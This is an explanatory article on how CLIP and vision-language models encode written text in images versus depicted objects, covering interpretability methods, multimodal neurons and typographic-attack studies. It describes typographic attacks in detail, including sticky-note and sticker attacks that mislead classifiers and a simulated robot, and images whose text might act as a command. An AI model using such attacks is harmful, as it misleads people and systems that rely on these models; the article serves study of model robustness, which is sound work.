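# How multimodal models internally represent written text versus depicted objects

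## How these models take in images and text

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, most often pictures and text. It can receive words in two forms. Typed text is entered directly as language, for example in a user's prompt. Image text is writing in the pixels of a picture, such as words on a shop sign, on a product label or in a screenshot. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, investigate how a model encodes image text, how that encoding relates to its encoding of the objects in the same picture, and whether a sentence in a picture can work as a command.

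In March 2021 OpenAI published a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a paper label that read "iPod". The company's image classifier, CLIP, ranked "iPod" above the name of the fruit. OpenAI had not separately trained CLIP to transcribe text. The accompanying paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), credits CLIP's developer Alec Radford with first observing that the model was learning to read.

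The wrong answer does not show what the network encoded about the writing. It may have encoded only that the picture contains writing (presence), which letters the writing has and in what order (spelling), or that the word stands for a music player (meaning). If the label carried a sentence such as "Answer 'pear'", a network might also encode that the sentence is an instruction to follow (authority). A network could encode some of these without the others. For example, it could detect writing in a script it cannot transcribe, connect a familiar logo with a product without representing the letters, or transcribe "Answer 'pear'" perfectly and still answer "apple". Evidence for one of the four is therefore not enough to establish another. The apple photograph mainly provides evidence about meaning. It cannot provide evidence about authority, because CLIP only scores how well a picture and a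 piece of text match and does not carry out requests.

### Contrastive models

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and training brings each image's vector close to the vector of its accompanying text.

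The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every picture and corresponds to no patch. The class token gathers information from all the patches over the layers of the network, and at the end the encoder projects this token alone into the space that images and captions share. Any information about the apple's label in CLIP's final vector must therefore come from the few patches over the paper, and the same vector also has to hold all the information about the fruit. OpenAI studied neurons in a version of CLIP with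 an older kind of image encoder, a ResNet. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) describes how that design also ends in an attention step that returns only a class token.

The text encoder lower-cases a caption and splits it into tokens, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. A typed "iPod" thus arrives as "ipod", while the photograph keeps its capital P. The encoder takes the vector at a marker that closes the caption and projects it into the shared space. The similarity of an image $I$ and a text $t$ is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

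$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

In each step of training CLIP, Radford and colleagues took 32,768 image-caption pairs and compared every image with every caption. The training rule raises the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowers that of the other roughly 1.07 billion. It doesn't explicitly reward reading, but when the caption of a shop front includes the shop's name, an encoder that recognizes the name on the sign can match the pair more easily. This is a likely reason why CLIP learned to read. By the same reasoning, the rule puts little pressure on the encoder to represent an object differently from its written name when the same caption would suit both.

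To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each candidate label, typically "A photo of a ..." with the label filled in, and CLIP compares the picture with all of them. The probability of label $c$ out of $C$ candidates is

$$p(c\mid I)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cdot \mathrm{sim}(I,t_c)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp\big(s\cdot \mathrm{sim}(I,t_k)\big)}$$

The scale factor $s$ is learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 in the formula. A factor this large turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. For example, if "iPod" had a similarity of 0.25 and "Granny Smith" 0.22 (invented figures), the exponents would differ by 3, the ratio would be about 20 to 1, and the probabilities would be near 95% and 5%. The probabilities also sum to one over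 the list of captions the user supplied, so a high probability for "iPod" means that the image vector is closer to that caption than to the others on the list. The same vector may still contain a lot of information about the apple, and a caption that mentioned both the fruit and the label might have scored higher than either one alone.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Vision transformers and language models share a basic plan. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and no layer overwrites it: each layer computes something and adds the result. In the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, with $Z^{l}$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $l$,

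$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

Leaving out a normalisation step, each layer has two parts. The attention part (MSA) moves information between positions, and a small network (MLP) works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to what is already there, so the final class token equals its starting value plus the sum of everything the layers added to it. A researcher can split that sum back into its separate contributions.

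The attention part itself splits into heads. What head $h$ in layer $l$ writes into the class token is

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and set how much the head takes from each position $i$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every picture and sets what the head copies. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an apple in *From Weights to Concepts*. The weights connect a patch of the fruit to the class token, and the matrix picks out a property such as its redness. Another head could draw on the patches over the paper label. In one CLIP model, Gandelsman and colleagues found a head whose output they could best describe with phrases like "A photo with the letter V".

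### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) answers in text. It joins an image encoder to a language model through a connector, a small network that converts visual vectors to the width of the language model's vectors. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, takes its encoder from CLIP and uses the connector to map the encoder's output into the space of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent typed tokens. The language model receives the grid of patch tokens rather than one summary vector, so detail that CLIP would have to fit into its class token can be spread across many tokens.

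Connectors often shrink the grid of patches before it reaches the language model. Google's Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches per image down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Several letters of small print can fit in one such square. These models also get more direct training in reading than CLIP did. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million images with transcriptions, plus about 30 million synthetic ones in another 29 languages.

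The simplest design inserts all visual tokens at the input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as putting the patch vectors into the context "like the embedding of any other token". Qwen3-VL does this too, but it also uses a design called DeepStack. It takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adds them to the visual positions in the first three layers of the language model. The 4-billion-parameter version has 36 layers, so anything that happens to image text halfway through the network happens well after the last visual features are added. In the original DeepStack model, the added features came from a higher-resolution view of the image instead. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that the newer Qwen3.5 keeps the connector at the input but no longer adds visual features in the language model's layers.

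A model's architecture does not show whether it relies more on the image features it receives at the input or on those added at later layers. To test this, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, gave the input and the later layers different versions of one photograph, with an object recoloured from red to blue in only one version, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later layers received the blue version, compared with 5% when only the input did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, 65 to 74% of answers changed when only the input received the blue version, and none changed when only the later layers did. Weaker evidence suggests that these two Qwen models also rely mainly on the input to read text in images. When Du and colleagues degraded pictures of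 short words at both the input and the later layers, then restored clean features only in the later layers, the models regained little of their lost reading accuracy.

Other designs keep visual vectors out of the language model's stream, and the text positions retrieve information from them at each layer. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained two such designs and the input-only design on the same data. The input-only design did best overall, with its largest lead on reading and video tasks. They attribute this to visual tokens inside the stream being able to attend to one another, so that letters spread over several patches can combine into a word. Filtering the finest spatial detail out of the visual tokens hurt the input-only design most, particularly on text and charts, which partly supports this explanation.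 However, the input-only design also used more computation for the same number of passes through the data, so its lead might be smaller with equal computation.

A few recent models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 uses a single matrix to project raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) placed matching captions, unrelated captions or no caption before the same photographs. The architecture allowed text to influence the vectors at the image positions from the start, but these vectors hardly changed with the caption through the first 12 of 48 layers, so those layers had in effect become an image encoder.

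Typed text enters the model in far fewer steps. A tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4, and the model looks up one stored vector for each piece, so the word is identified before the first layer runs. Text in an image doesn't come with vocabulary entries, so the network has to work out the word from the shapes of the letters. Designs that put visual tokens at the input then process image and text vectors of equal width in one sequence, through the same layers with the same weights. Special tokens can mark where an image begins and ends, but any difference between how the model handles a sentence in a picture and one in the prompt has to come from training. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that in the smallest model they examined, which has a language model of half a billion parameters, image and text vectors formed separate clusters in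 the middle layers and merged by the last layer.

Even in a shared stream, the word "iPod" is at the patch positions over the paper label, while the model produces its answer at the end of the sequence. The network must extract the text from the visual vectors and carry it to where it can affect the output, a step that Steinberg and Gal (2026) call routing in *Where Vision Becomes Text*. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must carry the text.

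### Tools for looking inside

All of the following methods need access to a model's activations (its internal vectors), so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to tell pictures with writing from pictures without. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain information that separates the two groups in an easily readable form. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something that goes with writing, such as white rectangles, rather than writing itself. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. Radford and colleagues give an idea of how much readable information can go unused. On most of their datasets, linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features did 10 to 25%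 better than CLIP's own caption matching, which works from the same features.

Ablation disables a component by replacing its output with zeros or an average, then measures what the model can no longer do. It can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement. When Du and colleagues removed the image information at the input of IBM's Granite Vision, accuracy on questions about object attributes was 12% with zeros in its place and 70% with an average. In the original DeepStack model, however, accuracy was 76% with zeros and 29% with the average. Gandelsman and colleagues found that they could replace the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers of CLIP to the final vector with averages and lose almost no accuracy. That test does not show that the early layers are dispensable, because it leaves out what they contribute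 through later layers. As a further safeguard, Steinberg and Gal ablated an equal number of randomly chosen heads to check that the damage was different.

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an apple with a paper label and the same apple with the label painted out, and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run the activation came from, that activation carries the difference and the rest of the network responds to it. But painting out the label also removes the paper's texture, so the effect may not come from the letters alone. A patch that has no effect is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. In experiments by Du and colleagues, patching the same features for the direction of stripes switched 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the input was clean and 81% when it was slightly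 blurred.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature represents one thing. SAEs can find features that nobody thought to look for. Gentile and colleagues point to two known weaknesses. SAEs trained on similar data can learn quite different sets of features, and a general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its role, so a "writing" feature might not activate on a stop sign. Even when a feature has a convincing label, researchers need to intervene on it to show that the model uses it.

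The logit lens applies the last step of a language model to a vector from an earlier layer or from a patch position. That step normally turns the final vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary. If the patches over the paper label yield "iPod", their vectors have come close to the model's own code for that word. Nonsense output from an early layer proves little, since the last step fits the final layer and earlier layers may use a different code. The lens also can't show whether a patch that yields "apple" contains the fruit or the printed word, which matters particularly for text in images.

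## What happens when a written word contradicts the object

In 2021, Goh and colleagues mislabelled several household objects by hand, including the apple labelled "iPod". In this method, which they called a typographic attack, someone adds written words to a scene and the model outputs the word instead of the object's name. An attacker needs no access to the network and, as OpenAI put it, "no more technology than pen and paper".

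Handmade examples show that an attack can work but not how often, so Goh and colleagues also ran an automated test. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and printed the same text on each one eight times, in the same font and positions. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features then picked a class. Without added text, it was right for 74.2% of images. An attack succeeded if the classifier picked the intended class, excluding images it had already put in that class. It labeled 95.4% of images as waste containers when the text was "trash", and 62.2% as great white sharks when the text was "shark". "Meow" led it to pick Siamese cat 46.5% of the time, and three dollar signs led it to pick piggy bank 36.4% of the time. The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. Printing "pizza" on one photograph of a chihuahua lowered the probability of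 "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

These rates are for strong attacks, not typical words. Goh and colleagues searched the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well as attacks, and they found other attacks by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. The piggy-bank attack came from a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI demonstrated it on a picture of a poodle.

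The "meow" and dollar-sign results also help to separate meaning from spelling. The classifier learned its classes from photographs, so it had no captions to match against the text, and neither "meow" nor a row of dollar signs spells the name of the predicted class. CLIP's image features must already have linked that writing to cats and money.

Goh and colleagues compared the errors with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. CLIP does a fixed amount of computation on each picture, so it cannot take longer on harder ones. It made many errors when they tested it on the same kind of stimuli.

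Writing can also help CLIP classify a picture correctly. Stanislav Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten class names onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of the plain pictures correctly, and 100% when each picture had the right name on it. CLIP therefore uses writing as evidence of what a picture shows, and on the web that evidence is usually reliable.

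### What a short list of captions hides

Some commentators objected in 2021 that the apple test forced the model to choose between two incomplete descriptions. Informal tests soon suggested that fuller captions, such as "an apple with a label saying iPod", greatly reduced the errors.

The numerical example below shows how this can happen. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) recorded CLIP similarities of 0.28 to 0.30 for objects that matched a text and 0.17 to 0.25 for objects that did not. The similarities in the example are invented but follow those ranges, and the probabilities use a scale factor of 100.

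| Candidate caption | Plain apple | Labelled apple | Labelled apple, three captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.29 (99.995%) | 0.27 (11.9%) | 0.27 (0.2%) |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.19 (0.005%) | 0.29 (88.1%) | 0.29 (1.8%) |
| "an apple with a label saying iPod" | not offered | not offered | 0.33 (98.0%) |

For the plain apple, the gap of 0.10 between the two similarities gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of "apple". The label raises the similarity for "iPod" by 0.10 and lowers the one for "apple" by only 0.02, which changes the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favor of "iPod". The probability of "apple" falls sharply even though its similarity is still above the range for unrelated objects. In a similar real case from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a model shown a photograph of a clock next to a note reading "taxi" gave "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. At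 a scale factor of 100, a similarity gap of 0.02 is enough to produce that split.

If the third caption scores highest, the image vector must still contain information about the fruit as well as the word, so CLIP did not mistake the apple for a music player. But the result doesn't show that CLIP encoded which of the two was written and which was physically present. The caption contains both "apple" and "iPod", and might score highest because of those words alone. A stricter test would add the caption "an iPod with a label saying apple", which uses the same words with the roles reversed. If CLIP gave both captions similar scores, it would have encoded the fruit and the word without encoding how they are related.

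### Captions that repeat the picture

The more often captions repeat words in their pictures, the more strongly CLIP's training favours reading. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured this repetition in LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion captioned web images that developers have used to train many open versions of CLIP. A text-recognition program found writing in 54.6% of the images. For about 60% of the images with writing, the caption repeated at least one visible word. Over the whole collection, 15% of caption words appeared exactly in their picture, or 30% counting near matches to allow for the program's misreadings.

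Part of the repetition comes from the way LAION's makers selected the data. They kept only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28, and CLIP gives higher scores when it can find the caption's words in the picture. Lin and colleagues tested this by painting over the writing, which lowered the average similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar shape, chosen without regard to where the writing was, lowered it only to 0.326. The writing itself therefore accounted for about 0.03 of the similarity, more than the gap that decides the apple example. In Conceptual 12M, which its makers filtered by rules instead of CLIP scores, only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture. Web captions repeat visible words even without CLIP filtering, but the filtering probably makes this repetition more common in the data. Neither count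 covers the pairs that OpenAI used for the original model.

Lin and colleagues then trained new models on subsets of three million image-caption pairs from LAION. A model trained on a random subset reached 20% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 19% when the pictures contained writing but the captions shared no words with it, and 1% when every word of every caption was visible in the picture. The writing did little harm unless a model could use it to match captions to pictures without learning anything about objects. Models trained only on images with writing were the best at matching a picture of a printed word to the same word typed.

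For a larger test, they removed every image with detected text and trained a model on the best 107 million of the rest. The average similarity between a printed word and its typed version was 0.163 for this model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a version trained on all of LAION-2B. These averages are only a rough guide to reading ability, because they don't show how similar each printed word was to the wrong typed words. The new model scored 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, but it was trained on about a quarter as much data, so the missing text may not be the reason for its lower score.

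Removing the text does make models worse at tasks that involve reading. Lin and colleagues repeated the three-million-pair experiment with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. It correctly answered 13.7% of questions about writing in pictures after training on images without text, compared with 19.1% after training only on images with text. The version trained without text was about two points better on ordinary visual questions.

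### Testing 99 models with sticky notes

A model that can read a word in an image does not necessarily choose it over the object. To measure how often models choose the word, Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 object labels and 206 words. They also made two edited versions of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they added the word back digitally in a standard font. The models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would score 50%.

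Across 99 contrastive models, average accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and by 36 with the digital one, presumably because uniform type is easier for these models to read. Accuracy also fell more when the note was larger. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the contrastive models and for several VLMs, which answered a multiple-choice question about the picture.

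| Model | Word covered | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, 336-pixel input | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP, base size | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
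| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

OpenAI's CLIP models were among the worst. The one in the table chose the written word for two thirds of the handwritten notes. The number of parameters in a contrastive model made no clear difference, but its training data did. For one architecture, accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68 to 92% depending on the training data. Training on a large unfiltered web collection gave 89%, while training on a subset selected with OpenAI's CLIP gave 71%. This fits the explanation based on repeated captions, since the filter favours pictures whose captions CLIP can read in the image.

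The design of the image encoder also seems to matter. SigLIP is a successor to CLIP whose training rule scores each image-caption pair separately. With the same training data, SigLIP models averaged 76% on the handwritten notes and CLIP models averaged 69%. Models with smaller patches tended to do worse, possibly because small patches preserve finer strokes. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 75%, and three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored 62 or 63%. The fourth, which is also the largest, scored 71%, so patch size can't fully explain the differences.

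All the LLaVA models in the test use the image encoder from the OpenAI model in the first row. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters were wrong on about 42% of the handwritten notes, and the 34-billion version on 15%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a weak encoder. But the 34-billion version is also built on a different language model, Yi, so size is not the only difference. Accuracy also follows size less consistently in other models. Gemma 3 did worse at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, scored only 71%.

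Two simple remedies failed. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but the models remained about as vulnerable as before. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points when tested alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. Accuracy fell from 55% to 45% on the handwritten notes, and also fell with the word covered. They tried only one alternative encoder and did not tune the training for it, so a better-adapted version might do better. The second remedy may have failed because tests of an encoder alone use its class token, while LLaVA receives the patch tokens, and robustness in one does not necessarily carry over to the other.

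The handwritten notes lowered GPT-4o's score by less than three points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about eight. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models several times, so these figures do not describe their current systems.

### Robots and layered lettering

Iranmanesh and Liu tested what happens when a robot acts on such an error. In a simulated home, the robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a set destination. A detector outlined each object in view, CLIP compared the cropped image with the request, and anything that scored at least 0.28 could become the target. They placed a sticker bearing the requested object's name on a surface along the route, where the robot would reach it before the real object. Out of 1,199 trial tasks, they used the 59 in which the robot could at least carry the object to its destination without a sticker present. With the sticker,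 the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%).

In 37 of those 40 cases the robot took the sticker itself. The word did not contradict any object in these cases, and the printed name alone was enough for CLIP to match the sticker to the request. In the other three cases the robot took a knife that lay in front of a partly hidden sticker. The choice of captions cannot explain these errors, because CLIP compared each crop only with the request, not with a list of alternatives. The robot also saved CLIP's scores in a map of the home. In several runs it explored elsewhere, then went back to pick up a sticker it had scored earlier.

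The success rate applies to a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu modified for the experiment. The standard version uses only the detector, which they say is not susceptible to written words. They added CLIP to represent robots that use CLIP to recognise objects. They separately confirmed that stickers could mislead one such system, which navigates but does not pick things up.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent VLMs on 300 images that each contain two competing phrases. Each letter of one phrase, drawn in thin outlines, lies over a letter of the other, formed by soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, ten volunteers read both phrases completely in 96% of the images. The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They transcribed the outlined phrase perfectly in 80 to 99.7% of cases,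 but none got the shaded phrase right in more than 1%, even when the prompt explained that there were two layers and how to read each one.

Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels erased the outlines. The same models then read the shaded phrase in 94 to 100% of cases, so they could recognise letters of that kind. At full size, they sometimes got a few shaded letters right and guessed the rest, but more often they gave an unrelated phrase or none at all. The correct letters suggest that the models still pick up some information about the shading when the outlines are present. But İncidelen and colleagues never showed the shaded phrase alone at full size, so the outlines may not be the only obstacle. They also used only one style of lettering. Because they tested reading, their results do not show how often these models would name a written word in place of an object.

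### Whether the object is lost or outvoted

When a model answers "iPod" for an apple labelled "iPod", it may have failed to encode the apple, or it may have encoded the apple but given more weight to the word. In the second case, removing the word's contribution should restore the right answer.

An accuracy score cannot distinguish the two, because it records only which name came first. The similarities behind it can mislead as well, since a cosine depends on the length of the whole image vector. Suppose that the label adds a component as long as the original vector, and at right angles both to it and to the caption vector for "apple". The image vector becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times longer, and the similarity to "apple" falls from 0.29 to

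$$\frac{0.29}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.21$$

This is in the range that Iranmanesh and Liu found for objects that do not match the text. But the vector still contains everything the fruit contributed, and a linear probe could recover it.

Correct answers can be just as ambiguous. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, several contrastive models trained on a medium-sized web collection chose the object over the handwritten word about 90% of the time, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 91%. Covering the word did not improve these models' accuracy, so they most likely read too poorly for it to affect their answers. Claude Sonnet 4 almost certainly read the notes and named the object anyway.

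The LLaVA results give some support to outvoting. The 34-billion-parameter version named the object in 85% of the photographs with handwriting, even though it received the pictures through the same kind of encoder that chose the word two thirds of the time when tested alone. The patch tokens must therefore usually have contained enough information to identify the object. The results don't show whether CLIP's class token also contains that information, and training LLaVA may also have altered the encoder. Researchers can test the class token by training a probe to name the object in pictures where CLIP chooses the word, or by switching off the attention heads that carry the word and checking whether CLIP then names the object.

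## Neurons and features that respond to words, pictures or both

Goh and colleagues also described a neuron in CLIP's image encoder that fires for photographs of spiders, for the comic-book hero Spider-Man and for a picture of the word "spider". A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes from its input, and it fires when that number is high. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal because they respond to one subject in several forms. The word "spider" appears in an image in these tests, so CLIP's text encoder plays no part in the response.

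Multimodal neurons could explain typographic attacks. If a classifier relies on a neuron that fires for both spiders and the word "spider", the neuron's output does not show which was in the picture. But researchers have also found units in both CLIP and VLMs that respond to writing regardless of its meaning, so these networks must distinguish writing from objects to some extent.

### A neuron for spiders, Spider-Man and a word

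Goh and colleagues mainly studied a mid-sized CLIP model with 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer. To find out what a neuron responds to, they searched a large image collection for the pictures that activated it most. They also rendered English words as images and ranked the words by how strongly they activated the neuron. Finally, they used feature visualisation, which changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation.

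Feature visualisation works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the result either mixes them or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as text, faces or logos, by maximising

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the activations that image $x$ produces in an earlier layer, and $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them. The weights $w$ come from a linear probe that distinguishes images of the theme from ordinary photographs, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron, so the second term rewards signs of the theme only where they also raise the neuron's activation. With text as the theme, the method searches for writing that makes the neuron fire.

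The spider neuron, number 244, responded to photographs, drawings and text. Goh and colleagues compared it with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. The detector fired for photographed faces but showed no significant response to drawn faces or to text.

Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a random sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layers to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and 6% remained unexplained. These figures don't measure how many neurons respond to text. Goh told Axios in *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that a majority of CLIP's neurons show evidence of multimodality, but the paper doesn't report what share of the neurons' overall response is due to text. Its closest figure is a count of neurons for places. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer,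 the five printed words with the strongest effect were all geographic.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can also give a misleading idea of what it usually responds to. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium-strength responses, which were much more common, were mostly to people of African descent. A researcher who looked only at the top images would have overestimated the role of writing and symbols.

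### The comparison with human concept cells

The spider neuron resembles cells that neuroscientists have recorded in people. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other names. OpenAI compares CLIP's neurons with recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in memory.

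The resemblance is limited to what the cells respond to, and even there it is imperfect. CLIP's neurons also fire, more weakly, for related subjects. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the neurons to the topics a language model learns from words that occur together, and warn that calling them "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into them.

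CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that this information is encoded as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated pattern. A search for single neurons can therefore miss words and objects that the network encodes well.

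### Spelling and meaning in one layer

Multimodal neurons are good evidence that CLIP encodes the meaning of text in images, but the layer that contains them also holds information about whether text is present and how it is spelled. Goh and colleagues fed the image encoder pictures of words printed in black on white and compared the activations. At first, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mainly because all such pictures look alike. After they removed this shared component by subtracting the average activation over 10,000 printed words, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, which they report as evidence of a learned bias.

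After the subtraction, the nearest neighbours of a printed word were mostly words with related meanings. For "xbox" they included "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Console", but also "Box" and "Lightbox", which share its letters but have little to do with games. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". "Pairs" is "Paris" with two letters swapped, so the network may have partly confused the two.

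A few neurons in the same layer respond to letter patterns rather than meanings. One "-ing" detector fires roughly according to how many letters would have to change for the text to match its preferred string, and it works across font sizes and on rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspect that these typographic neurons help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read. They also found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" sometimes gave "queen", as it does with language models' word vectors, but only when they left these neurons out of the calculation.

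Other neurons seem to combine unrelated meanings because the words for them are spelled similarly. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines, and the name Philip. Another responds to angels, the words "Los Angeles", and California on an unlabelled map. Goh and colleagues caution that some of these combinations could be coincidences, since every neuron responds to many things.

The difference between detecting writing and representing its meaning is clearer in non-Latin scripts. CLIP recognised Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing well enough to activate the neurons for the corresponding regions, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it connected a word in such a script with its meaning. A "positivity" neuron did respond to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though CLIP's developers had filtered its training data for English.

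*Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) tested spelling and meaning separately, using pairs of words that mean the same but look different and pairs that look similar but differ in meaning. In the early layers of the models studied, information about spelling and meaning competed. Later layers distinguished meanings better, but largely because they separated similar spellings better. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block. A neuron that seems to respond to a word's meaning may therefore respond partly to its letters, especially before the last layers.

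### What a code for spelling could look like

Goh and colleagues did not work out how CLIP's typographic neurons detect the order of letters. Agrawal and Dehaene studied this question in a much simpler network in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024). The network, CORnet-Z, has stages named V1, V2, V4 and IT after areas of the primate visual system. They trained it to classify 1,000 kinds of object, then added 1,000 written words as further classes. The words varied in font, case, size and position. The version trained on French words recognised 88% of test words, while accuracy on objects hardly changed. In the layer before the output, the number of units that preferred a script to faces and objects rose from about 4 to between 40 and 100.

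To read FORM and FROM as different words, a network has to encode where each letter is. It also has to recognise FORM anywhere in the picture, so it cannot simply record the location of each letter on the image. Agrawal and Dehaene found that they could explain much of the response $r$ of a word-selective unit by adding up contributions from letters at particular places in the word:

$$r \approx \sum_{\ell,\,p}\beta_{\ell,p}\,x_{\ell,p}$$

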